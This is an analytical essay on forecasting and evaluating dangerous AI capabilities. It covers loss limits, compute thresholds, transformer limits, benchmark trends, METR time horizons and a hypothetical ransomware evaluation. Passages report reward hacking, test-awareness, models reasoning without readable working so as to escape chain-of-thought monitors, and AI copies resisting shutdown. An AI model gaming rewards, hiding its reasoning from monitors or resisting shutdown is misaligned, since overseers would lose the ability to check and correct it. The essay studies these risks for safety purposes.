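Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a reasonable third party could fairly easily make a shared dataset for all the leading companies. A forecaster could then write a proper resolution rule. Until that dataset exists, a public forecast about loss depends on each company choosing to publish its results, but an outside tester can at least check a forecast about surviving copies by running the system and counting them.

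### When companies have to stop at a number

The rest of the dispute is about limits. Larsen and colleagues give a deliberately silly example of how a company could get around a limit on perplexity. A very capable model could probably manage without the letter Z. If it gives Z zero probability, a single Z in the test text makes its perplexity infinite, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Auditors would notice that trick, but they might have more trouble with a company that has stopped training its models to predict the next token and adopted another objective for what it says are good reasons.

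Kaplan also complains that companies could manipulate loss, and points to less obvious methods, such as changing how training winds down in its last phase. As 机器之心 summarises the argument, a company can worsen its model's loss with almost no harm to its business, because customers don't pay for good prediction of text. To look weak on a capability index, a company would have to sell a worse product or lie about its results. Manheim partly disagrees, and thinks loss is harder to manipulate than most alternatives.

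A loss limit could also push companies towards smaller pretrained models with much heavier reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more dangerous. Anthropic trains its models on thousands of reinforcement-learning tasks, and a mistake in one task's rewards can teach a model to chase its score at the expense of what the developer wanted. Kaplan compares four Claude models that went through the same later training. Those built on stronger pretrained models scored better on an automated audit of misaligned behaviour, where lower is better: 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Four models is a small sample, and Kaplan acknowledges that Fable 5.2 showed the most awareness of being tested, which may partly explain its good score.

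Larsen and colleagues add that companies would keep discovering better training methods while the limit was in force. Someone could steal these methods, or a company that left the agreement could use them all at once. Larsen and colleagues prefer other ways of slowing down, but they still support a loss limit because they think a flawed standard that companies can amend is better than none.

Most of this matters more to the companies than to a forecaster. If people only watch a number, developers have little reason to distort it. But once a company has promised to stop at 0.70, when its models reach 0.70 depends partly on how the company behaves under its promise, which the old trend predicts poorly.

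### Abilities that nobody has thought to test

A list of dangerous functions can include only those that somebody has thought of. Loss doesn't have this gap, since an unforeseen ability may well come with a fall in loss even if no test for it exists. Pachocki treats this as an advantage. He admits that he can't name the capabilities he expects in the 0.68 to 0.70 window, and adds that current tests may not cover them.

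Mathematics is the main example so far. According to overfeed.news, Pachocki's post dates the start of groundbreaking mathematical results to a model with a log-perplexity of about 0.76, but that link was drawn afterwards. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, as saying that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's scale. A forecaster in 2023 who knew that a model would reach 0.76 in 2026 could have guessed that it would do something impressive, but would not have known whether to warn mathematicians, banks or hospitals.

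A forecast of falling loss signals danger without identifying what the danger is. It is useful only to people whose precautions don't depend on the particular danger. A developer, for example, can protect the weights better, delay release to customers and test the model more widely. The forecast doesn't help a hospital decide when to start keeping offline copies of its records.

Pachocki acknowledges this difficulty in his post. Larsen and colleagues list four weaknesses that he acknowledges: loss is hard to compare between laboratories, it is detached from tests that people can act on, it misses progress outside pretraining, and nobody knows its floor. The floor is the lowest loss any model could reach, and it is above zero because some text, such as a randomly chosen password, is unpredictable for every model. Without knowing the floor, a forecaster can't tell whether a curve that has fallen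 steeply for a year has much further to fall.

These weaknesses are a good reason not to rely on loss alone, but loss still has its advantage over a list of functions. A forecaster who publishes probabilities for only ten named dangers leaves readers to assume that an eleventh is unlikely.

### Training compute as a reason to look closer

Training compute is a cruder measure than loss but has had far more influence on the law. The EU's AI Act bases its legal category on what a model can do and treats training compute as rebuttable evidence of that. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", which it defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A developer can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold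 as posing systemic risk, using criteria such as its benchmark results and number of users, and can change the threshold as technology improves.

In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defend using compute as a first filter for finding models that deserve a closer look, because it correlates with capability and risk and outsiders can check it. They also call it an imperfect proxy for risk and say that regulators should not use it alone to decide what precautions a developer must take, but should also consider tests and risk assessments. The forecasting equivalent would be to use expected compute to decide which future models to study, and to state the forecast of danger in other terms.

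A training-compute threshold can be rough and still be useful if its mistakes are mostly false alarms. Those mean some paperwork for the developer of a harmless model, whereas a dangerous model that falls below the threshold may escape attention entirely. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year had taken less than 10^26 FLOP to train, often much less. 机器之心 reports that these include models that advanced the frontier, and that recent laws in California and New York set their thresholds at 10^26 FLOP. Anthropic had been asking since June for a threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

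Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, had already warned that laws on advanced AI largely assume that capability gains come from more pretraining, while developers were turning to reasoning at run time. According to McCandlish's disclosure, better methods can also reduce the compute needed for training itself. Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 FLOP in one training run, although it would still need a great deal of compute for experiments and for generating data.

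Forecasters who had predicted that the danger would come from a model trained with 10^26 FLOP would have been watching for the wrong thing in 2026. A lower threshold would help for a while, but it would also catch more harmless models and become less useful as methods kept improving.

### What an architecture can never do

Some people argue from architecture that certain dangers can't arise. If transformers could never do something, and every leading model were a transformer, a forecaster could rule it out. The computer scientist Yann LeCun has made an informal argument of this kind in talks since 2023. A language model produces one token at a time, so if each token has a chance e of taking the answer off the correct path, the chance that an answer of n tokens is correct is (1 − e)^n. With e at one in 1,000 and an answer of 10,000 tokens, that is about one in 22,000.

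The formula assumes that mistakes are independent and that later tokens cannot correct them. A model that rereads its work and fixes an error violates the second assumption. The groundbreaking mathematical results that Pachocki describes would have been nearly impossible if long chains of reasoning failed at close to the rate the formula predicts.

Mathematicians have proved more careful results, including one about parity, the task of deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. In *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (2020), Michael Hahn proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can't do this for strings of every length if each attention unit attends to only one position. For ordinary attention, which spreads over many positions, Hahn showed that the model's confidence must fall towards 50% as strings get longer. In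 *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* (2022), David Chiang and Peter Cholak built a transformer by hand that gets parity right at every length. They also showed that layer normalisation, a standard component that Hahn's analysis had left out, can restore the lost confidence, so the limit Hahn proved for a simplified network did not hold for a slightly more realistic one.

William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved a broader limit in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023). A transformer has the same number of layers for a long input as for a short one, so it can do only a fixed number of steps in sequence before it must produce a token. They showed that circuits of fixed depth can simulate such a network if its numbers have limited precision. If L ≠ P, this means that some problems, such as solving systems of linear equations, are ones that no such network can solve for every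 input size. L ≠ P is the conjecture that some problems a computer can solve in reasonable time require more than a tiny amount of memory.

Written-out reasoning changes the result, because each token the model writes becomes input for another pass through all the layers. For parity, the model can write whether the count of 1s so far is odd or even. For the string 1, 0, 1, 1 it writes "odd, odd, even, odd", and each step needs only the previous word and the next digit. Merrill and Sabharwal's *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) shows how much this helps. If the number of written steps grows with the logarithm of the input's length, the gain is slight. If it grows in proportion to the length, transformers can handle every problem that needs only a fixed amount of memory, including parity. If it can grow as any polynomial of the length, transformers can solve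 exactly the problems that ordinary computers can solve in polynomial time, under some assumptions about the network's details.

So the same architecture is severely limited or hardly limited at all, depending on whether the system lets it write. These theorems also concern inputs of every length, while an attacker only needs the model to succeed at lengths that occur in practice. And they apply to the network, not to the system around it. A transformer that fails at parity can write a three-line program that counts the 1s and run it with a tool. The theorems can also lead forecasters to overestimate a model, because a proof that suitable weights exist doesn't mean that training will find them.

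An impossibility claim is much more useful to a forecaster when it holds for systems of any structure. Claude Shannon proved in the 1940s that a message encrypted with a truly random key, as long as the message and used only once, is unreadable to anyone without the key. The proof rules out the function of reading the message without the key for every system, including transformers, their successors and large teams of both.

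### Reasoning that people can read

The limit on sequential steps has a safety benefit. A transformer has to write in order to reason for long, so people and monitoring programs can read much of its reasoning. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) makes this argument and describes the written reasoning as a form of working memory that transformers need for sufficiently hard tasks. Other designs could reason for just as long by passing internal numbers from one step to the next without turning them into words, which would leave nothing for a person to read.

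Unreadable reasoning is the best example of a hazard that lies in structure. It harms nobody by itself, but it weakens a safeguard against other harms, because a monitor can no longer detect a plan in the text before the model acts on it. Winter (2026), in *Suspicious Minds*, argues that advances in capability must not reduce people's ability to scrutinise AI. A forecast that developers will move to designs with unreadable reasoning is a forecast about structure, and companies that want to agree not to use such designs need that forecast.

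The safeguard can also weaken without a new design. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that several properties that allow people to monitor AI systems were weakening. The underlying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some were weakening faster than the institute had expected. In one test, models had to answer mathematics problems without writing any working. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the hardest that earlier models had solved would take about 6 minutes.

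AISI measured this by behaviour. Its testers didn't need to know GPT-6 Astra's architecture, and knowing it would not have given them the figure of 40 minutes. A forecaster can likewise predict that by a certain date some leading model will solve day-long problems without writing anything a person can read. That forecast covers both a transformer that does more in each pass and a design that carries numbers from one pass to the next.

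Loss is, however, a good predictor of a model's ability to reason without writing. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), an OpenAI study by Wang and others, found that this ability closely tracks improvements in pretraining. Pachocki therefore expects the main methods of checking models to get worse as loss falls further. This is probably the most useful forecast anyone has drawn from OpenAI's curve, since it concerns a specific hazard with a measured link to loss, unlike forecasts of "transformative capabilities".

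机器之心 reports that Kaplan accepts that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 can control its written reasoning on request better than earlier models could, but disputes the conclusion drawn from this finding. Monitoring models can improve along with the models they watch, and Kaplan judges unrestrained reinforcement learning to be the larger risk. Whether the monitors keep up depends on both systems and how they interact, so it can't be determined from the loss or architecture of just one of them.

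### Intelligence as a matter of mechanism

Some philosophers hold that a system's intelligence depends on how it works. Ned Block gave the classic argument in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), which describes a machine that stores every sensible conversation that could fit into an hour. The number of these conversations is finite because people can type only so much in that time. Whenever a judge types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that matches the exchange so far and sends the next line. It would converse as well as a person, but Block thinks it would have no intelligence because its programmers did all the thinking in advance. He concludes that two systems can behave alike even if only one is intelligent.

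If Block is right, a forecast of *intelligent* machines has to be at least partly about mechanism. Pachocki's view of AI is somewhat similar, since he locates intelligence in compression and treats the many techniques built on top as ways of harnessing it. On that view, loss comes close to measuring intelligence itself. Block's machine would fall far short of the same standard, because a table of every conversation compresses almost nothing.

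A forecast of danger doesn't need to settle whether a system is intelligent. If Block's machine, which picks its replies from a stored list, talked a pensioner out of their savings, the loss would be the same as if an intelligent system had done it. Knowing the mechanism still helps predict how a system will perform on cases nobody has tested. Suppose two agents each find 60 of 100 planted flaws, one by looking them up in a list and the other by working out what the program does. On a program written yesterday, the list is useless, but the second agent may still find most of the flaws. Knowing how each agent works gives a forecaster good reason to expect this difference, while the test scores alone give none.

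Testers can recover some of this information from behaviour by changing the questions, as Harding and Sharadin recommend, and checking whether the answers change correctly. A list of stored answers could help less as the tasks in a forecast become more varied and unfamiliar, since Block's table would need more entries than there are atoms in the observable universe. A forecast that some system will find flaws in programs written after its training ended already rules out such a list without describing how the system works.

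## How numerical forecasts differ under the two wordings

Someone who predicts that an AI system will find flaws in unfamiliar programs still has to give a probability and a date. Forecasters usually get these by extending a trend in some number, such as training compute or benchmark scores. They choose what to predict separately from what evidence to use, so a forecaster can predict an effect from training compute, much as people predict floods from rainfall. Most numerical forecasts that researchers have checked against results are of test scores, and predicting a test score is closer to the function wording than to the model wording.

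### Six ways to predict a test score

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compares six methods for predicting how well the best language models will do on a benchmark. Each method starts from either a model's training compute or its release date. Two of the methods predict the benchmark score directly from that input. The other four first predict a measure of general ability, then use it to predict the score.

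The forecasts use two measures of general ability. The first is PC-1, short for first principal component, a simple capability index. It is the weighted sum of several benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models. The second is a rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models and pick the better one. The Elo formula, which comes from chess, turns those choices into a rating for each model.

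Let x be the release date or the logarithm of compute, z the measure of general ability, and y the benchmark score. The direct methods use

y = σ(ax + b)

and the two-step methods use

z = cx + d, then y = σ(ez + f)

where σ is the same S-shaped curve as in the capability formula, and the other letters are constants fitted to past models. The straight line means that ability rises by the same amount every year, or with every tenfold increase in compute. The curve keeps the score between 0 and 1. If ez + f goes from −2 to 0 to 2 to 4, the score goes from 12% to 50% to 88% to 98%. Steady progress in ability therefore looks slow at first, then fast, then slow again.

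Pimpale and colleagues tested the methods on 38 models and six benchmarks. They sorted the models by release date into four groups, fitted the formulas to the oldest group and predicted the scores of the next. They repeated this with the two oldest groups and then the three oldest. The table gives the root-mean-square error for frontier models, which is roughly the size of a typical miss but gives large misses more weight. An error of 0.1 is ten percentage points.

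| Middle step | Starting from training compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.119 | 0.125 |
| chat rating | 0.197 | 0.095 |
| PC-1 | 0.105 | 0.082 |

Release date predicted scores better than compute when the forecast used either intermediate step, but slightly worse when it used neither. When Pimpale and colleagues predicted scores for all the models instead of just the frontier ones, release date alone did much worse, with an error of 0.146 compared with 0.102 for compute alone.

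The likely reason is that companies release small, cheap models alongside large ones. A release date can't distinguish a small model from a large one released the same week, but compute usually can. This matters less at the frontier, where only the best models count. Pimpale and colleagues suggest that the release date of a frontier model reflects both growing compute and better training methods, whereas a compute figure leaves out the methods.

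### What a release date stands for

A forecaster who uses release dates to predict frontier scores is just extending the trend in the best performance so far, whichever model achieved it. Koh and Magee did much the same for information storage across punch cards, tapes and disks. The date itself describes neither a function nor a structure, since two models released on the same day can have different architectures and very different abilities.

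All six methods predict a benchmark score, and none of them uses a model's architecture. The comparison is therefore evidence about which inputs to use in a forecast, and only indirectly about how to word one. It suggests that someone who knows nothing about the design of future models can predict frontier scores about as well as someone who knows their training compute.

The test favored compute as a predictor because Pimpale and colleagues used each model's estimated compute. A forecaster in 2026 doesn't know how much compute the best model of 2028 will use and would have to predict it, which would add another error, while the date is part of the forecast and needs no predicting. But the test also put compute at a disadvantage by counting only pretraining. Refinement after pretraining affects which answers people prefer, and that may be why compute predicted so badly when the forecast went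 through chat ratings.

The samples are also small. Only a few of the 38 models were at the frontier, and some test periods lasted just two months. Which models count as frontier depends on the input, since a model can be the best for its cost without being the best for its date, so the two columns may not cover the same models. The difference between 0.082 and 0.105, about two percentage points, is therefore weak evidence.

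Pimpale and colleagues based their forecasts on release date and chat ratings, even though this combination came second in their tests. They chose it because companies no longer publish the training compute of most frontier models, while release dates are public and almost every frontier model has a chat rating.

### Scaling laws for a single model family

A scaling law is a formula that predicts how a model's results improve as its developers increase its size, data or compute. It works best within one model family, where scale is the main thing that changes.

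Suppose a family of models scores 100 on some index with 10^24 FLOP of training compute and gains 10 points with every tenfold increase. The scaling law for that family predicts a score of 120 at 10^26 FLOP. Suppose another company then finds a better recipe, whose models score 112 at 10^24 FLOP and gain the same 10 points per tenfold increase. Its model scores 132 at 10^26 FLOP. Both laws are right, but a forecaster who had only the first would underestimate the best available model by 12 points. Making up those 12 points with the old recipe would take about 16 times as much compute.

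Two methods from 2024 try to deal with this. *Observational Scaling Laws* (Ruan et al.) assumes that model families differ in how efficiently they turn compute into general ability, but that a given level of ability leads to much the same benchmark scores in every family. *Sloth* (Polo et al.) also gives each family its own efficiency, and can predict a large model's scores from smaller models in the same family. Both methods can compare existing families. But as Pimpale and colleagues point out, neither can predict a new family's scores until someone has tested some of its models. A scaling law that predicts one family's scores directly from compute leaves out progress between families, so it will tend to forecast scores that are too low.

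A family-specific law gives a company what it needs to decide whether to train a larger version of its own model. A hospital worried about attacks from any system needs a forecast of the frontier, for which the family-specific law gives only a minimum.

### One model, two scaffolds and two forecasts

Even a forecast about one named model needs to specify the scaffold. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real bugs in open-source software. To solve each problem, a system must fix the bug so that a set of tests passes. Pimpale and colleagues ran Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a scaffold with a command line, a Python interpreter, a file editor and a limit of 50 messages per problem, and it solved about 33% of the problems. With the best public scaffold known to use the same model, it solved 62.2%.

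The better scaffolds usually allow more run-time compute and build in knowledge of the benchmark. For example, they may use separate prompts for finding the fault, writing a test and trying again. The 29-percentage-point difference comes entirely from parts of the system that a forecast about "Claude 3.5 Sonnet" does not cover.

Pimpale and colleagues made separate forecasts for simple and highly developed scaffolds. They expected the best scaffolds to reach 90% on SWE-bench Verified around March 2026 and the simple one to reach that score in January 2028, so the choice of scaffold alone moved the forecast by 22 months. For Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, the two dates were only six months apart, December 2026 and June 2027. They think the gap was smaller because people had put much less effort into scaffolds for Cybench.

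The forecasts for January 2026 had mixed success. For SWE-bench Verified, they were 54% with the simple scaffold and 87% with the best ones. Anthropic had reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, the highest score of any major release by January, so the forecast for the best scaffolds was about six points too high. The forecast for the simple scaffold was about 20 points too low, since the same model solved 74.4% on the benchmark's own leaderboard with a minimal scaffold that gave it little more than a command line. For Cybench, the forecasts were 55% and 66%, and Anthropic reported about 82% for Claude Opus 4.5.

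Two of these three misses were larger than the typical error in the earlier tests, which is unsurprising for forecasts made almost a year ahead. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts might be too low, because they had fitted the formulas mostly to models built before run-time reasoning became common. The gap between simple and elaborate scaffolds also shrank from 29 points to about six, presumably because developers had trained the newer models to do on their own much of what elaborate scaffolds used to make them do.

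### When a benchmark wears out

In February 2026 OpenAI said that SWE-bench Verified no longer measured progress at the frontier. Models had seen some of the problems and their solutions during training. OpenAI had also examined 138 problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59% of them had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. These make up about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, or 16%. A model that solved every problem correctly, but never matched what the faulty tests required, could score as low as 84%.

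Because some of the tests were faulty, even a perfect programmer who had not seen the original solutions might have scored below the predicted 87%. A model could still pass some of the faulty tests if it had memorized the solutions during training. A forecast of "90% on SWE-bench Verified" could therefore come true because of memorization or fail because of errors in the tests, and either result would be weak evidence of how well AI repairs software.

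A forecast by function depends less on any one benchmark. "Some system can repair 90% of newly reported faults in programs it has not seen" still makes sense when a particular benchmark is no longer useful, because testers can collect new faults. But they have to do this and check the tests before the forecast can resolve. A forecaster who prefers a named benchmark can at least state in advance which test will replace it if experts find that it no longer works.

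Benchmarks also become uninformative when they saturate, meaning the best models get almost everything right. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) cites a finding that nearly half of 60 widely used benchmarks show signs of saturation. The paper tests whether the way models solve easy problems can predict how they would do on hard ones. It uses only problems that the three best models of the previous half-year had all solved. A language model compares pairs of correct solutions, one from a new model and one from an older model of known ability, and the researchers use these comparisons to predict the new model's results on harder problems.

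For 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026, this reduced the average squared error by a factor of 5.3, compared with assuming that each new model was as good as the average older one. But in a repeat of the exercise for earlier periods, judges calibrated on models from late 2024 underestimated the first reasoning models of early 2025. A family-specific scaling law can fail in the same way, because both methods depend on a relationship found in existing models that may not hold for a new kind of model.

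### Measuring progress in human working time

METR's time horizon doesn't have a ceiling at 100%. Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) and their colleagues at METR introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. They define it as the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs AI agents on the same tasks and fits a curve:

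P(success) = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is the time a task takes a human, and h is the model's time horizon. This is the same capability formula from educational testing, with log h as the capability, log t as the difficulty and β as the steepness.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long a model works alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The even chance of success is an average across tasks, so a model's chance on a particular two-hour task can be higher or lower. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always completed about a third, always failed about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

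In March 2025 the best models had a horizon of about 50 minutes, and the horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. At that pace it would have reached about six hours by November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours and a doubling time of about 3.6 months, so a forecast from the seven-month trend would have been too low by a factor of about 4.5. Some of the difference may come from the tasks, since Kinniment and colleagues used a new, harder set. METR considered measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its earlier set.

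To reach a working month of 167 hours, the horizon must double about 2.6 times (log₂(167/27)). At one doubling every 3.6 months, this takes about nine months, until around September 2027. At one every seven months, it takes about 18 months, until around June 2028.

Errors in the starting point matter as well. METR (2026) says that its error bars have usually been about a factor of two in each direction, and wider for recent models. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data, allowing for uncertainty in how long people take. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But if the measured human times are systematically too long or too short, by about as much as one person differs from another, all the horizons move by a factor of 2.3. If an error of that size applied to the 27-hour figure, the wait for a one-month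 horizon would be:

| True horizon in November 2026 | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 62 hours | 5 months | 10 months |
| 27 hours | 9 months | 18 months |
| 12 hours | 14 months | 27 months |

The dates in the table range from April 2027 to early 2029. Even this wide range is useful to a company that needs two years to better protect its model weights, because every date comes within about two and a quarter years.

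The table assumes that each doubling is as hard as the last. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) dropped the assumption that difficulty rises in proportion to the logarithm of the time a task takes people, and refitted the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Outside that range, the relationship between difficulty and the logarithm of time was close to a straight line, which gives the extrapolation some support, but a task that takes a month is far longer than most of the tasks METR has timed.

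### Which month of work?

A forecast that "AI will do a month of human work by September 2027" would go well beyond METR's measurements. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success. The people it times are new to the task, like freelancers, and an employee who already knew the project would often be quicker. METR has also found that agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when automatic checks score it, and it expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude between kinds of work.

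The size of that gap is in dispute. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the technology writer Naam compares benchmark-based horizons with data that OpenAI and Google have published on how their own staff use AI. The comparison uses a stricter horizon, the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. For the same models, the horizons inferred from a capability index are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

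Naam also lists several objections, including that some of the tasks may be impossible. If nobody could do 15% of the tasks that staff assign, a model would have to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, and its measured horizon could be very short for reasons unrelated to its ability. Naam's comparison also relies on horizons estimated from an index, which adds further error. The factor of 33 is too uncertain to use as a correction, but it is a good reason not to treat a horizon on tidy tasks as a horizon on office work.

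A forecast of dangerous capabilities has to consider which kind of work the threat model involves. Finding a flaw in a program and showing that it can be exploited is fairly close to METR's tasks, because the attacker can check the result automatically. Keeping copies of an AI model running for a month while people try to shut them down is much messier. The same 27-hour horizon could therefore support an early date for one dangerous function and a much later date for another.

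### The trend in a capability index

On the Epoch Capabilities Index, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Because the index draws on many tests, it can keep rising after some of them saturate. Epoch AI found that the best score rose almost twice as fast in the two years to late 2025 as in the two years before, speeding up around April 2024. A separate Epoch AI analysis found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of progress, including the index and METR's time horizon, apparently because of reasoning models.

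Extrapolating the index from November 2025 would have underestimated the best score a year later. OpenAI's o1 had the best score in December 2024, at 142.3, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had the best in November 2025, at 154.0. Another year at the same rate would have brought the best score to about 167. Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November 2026 gave Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 174. The trend would have reached that score around the middle of 2027, so the extrapolation was roughly seven months behind. A forecaster in early 2024 who extended the slower trend of the preceding years would have been much further off.

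Two models can also have about the same index score but differ a lot at a particular job. Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra are at the top of the index with roughly equal scores. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested them and four other models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of the six met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task, and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 17 points less than Fable 5.2. Someone who had correctly predicted an index score of 174 would have had no basis for predicting that difference.

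Forecasts may also depend on whose models count. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic and estimated that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times. At twice the speed, a capability that the old trend put 12 months away would arrive in six months, or in four to nine months across the whole range.

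Mowshowitz adds that the scores of public models alone could also fit a single jump followed by progress at the old rate, but that Anthropic's unreleased models make this reading much harder to maintain. A forecast about "any AI system" should therefore have an earlier date than one about "any model that the public can use", although outsiders will find it harder to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Outsiders can read the report's conclusions about risk but can't redo the estimate.

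### Asking experts the same thing in two ways

Many forecasts come from asking people, and the wording of the question has a large effect on their answers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. The survey asked some of them when unaided machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others when machines would be able to do the same for every *occupation*. Both questions were about feasibility, not adoption.

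An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines should be able to do every occupation no later than they can do every task. But in the combined answers, the date for a 50% chance was 2047 for all tasks and 2116 for all occupations, 69 years later. The dates for a 10% chance were closer but still ten years apart, 2027 for tasks and 2037 for occupations.

Earlier surveys found a similar gap. In the 2022 survey, researchers' forecasts reached an even chance in 2060 for all tasks and in 2164 for all occupations. In the 2016 survey, they reached it after about 45 years for tasks and more than 120 for occupations. Between 2022 and 2023, after ChatGPT came out, the date for all tasks moved 13 years earlier. The gap between the two wordings in 2023 was more than five times as large as that shift.

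The difference has several plausible explanations. "Task" may suggest something short, like translating a page, while "occupation" brings to mind everything a surgeon or a teacher does in a year. The researchers who answered about occupations first considered several particular jobs, which may have made them think of obstacles. Some may have forecast when machines would actually replace workers, despite being told to consider only feasibility. The survey results don't show which explanation is right.

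All these dates were given before reasoning models existed and are too old to use as forecasts, but the gap between them still shows that wording a question by function does not make people's answers consistent, since both questions describe a function and leave the architecture open. An organiser can put both wordings to the same people, show them any contradiction and let them revise their answers. A narrower question would also help, because respondents have much less freedom to imagine different events when asked "Can some system keep three copies running for a week on machines it obtained itself?" than when asked about "every task" or "every occupation".

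## How evaluations differ under the two wordings

An evaluator must build and run a test to decide whether a system can keep three copies of itself running for a week, but mostly needs the developer's records to decide whether a model took more than 10^26 FLOP to train. Each evaluation can miss dangers that the other would catch.

### One model, two evaluators

Suppose a company has a model called Heron 1, which outside testers found harmless last year. In March the company finishes Heron 2, which has the same architecture and training recipe but took three times as much compute, 6 × 10^25 FLOP. The government wants to know whether Heron 2 could break into a mid-sized company's network and lock its files for ransom. (Heron and its numbers are imaginary.)

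An evaluator who goes by model properties checks Heron 2's training compute and pretraining loss. The compute is below a limit of 10^26 FLOP, and the loss is slightly lower than Heron 1's but still above the level that would cause concern. The previous model in Heron 2's family passed its tests, so the evaluator carries those results over. This takes an afternoon, and the evaluator could have done most of it before training began.

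An evaluator using the functional wording starts with a threat model. People who investigate ransomware attacks describe the usual steps: get into the network, obtain an administrator's rights, reach the file servers, and lock the files before anyone notices. The evaluator builds ten practice networks and sets the alarm threshold at five takeovers. The evaluator gives Heron 2 a scaffold with a command line and $20 of run-time compute per network, and spends weeks improving the prompts. Heron 2 takes over three of the networks. The evaluation takes two months and could not start until Heron 2 existed.

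Both evaluators clear Heron 2. By September, the company has given customers a new scaffold that lets several copies of the model work together, a network-scanning tool, and a much larger run-time budget.

| | March | September |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 6 × 10^25 FLOP | 6 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Pretraining loss | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Scaffold | one agent with a command line | a team of agents with a network scanner |
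| Run-time compute per network | $20 | $500 |
| Practice networks it can take over | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

The property evaluator has no reason to repeat the evaluation, because none of the recorded numbers have changed. A measure that combined training compute with run-time compute would reflect the bigger budget, but not the teamwork or the scanner.

The function evaluator asked what Heron 2 could do, and that question also covers the September system. But the recorded answer comes from a test with the March scaffold, so until somebody repeats the test, the function evaluator is just as wrong. A rule could require a new test whenever the company changes the scaffold, the tools or the budget. That rule would not help with scaffolds that customers build, so the evaluator also has to leave a margin for scaffolds better than the one tested.

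It is hard to know how big that margin should be. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, describe a benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of one common kind of software flaw. When other researchers gave the same model a better scaffold, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when allowed several tries. No sensible margin would have covered that gap. Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, conclude that tests can establish a lower bound on a system's capabilities but not an upper bound.

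### From a danger to a score

To produce Heron 2's score of three out of ten, the evaluator started with a function (holding a company's files for ransom), broke it into subfunctions, and built a proxy task, which is a safe stand-in for the real thing. A flaw in any of these steps makes the score less informative.

Evaluators may test the wrong function because nobody has thought of the right one. Heron 2 might be mediocre at breaking into networks but excellent at impersonating a finance director who needs an urgent payment. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) think that evaluators working with experts could perhaps list every route a human criminal would find. They don't think evaluators could do the same for AI systems acting on their own, which may find routes that people don't.

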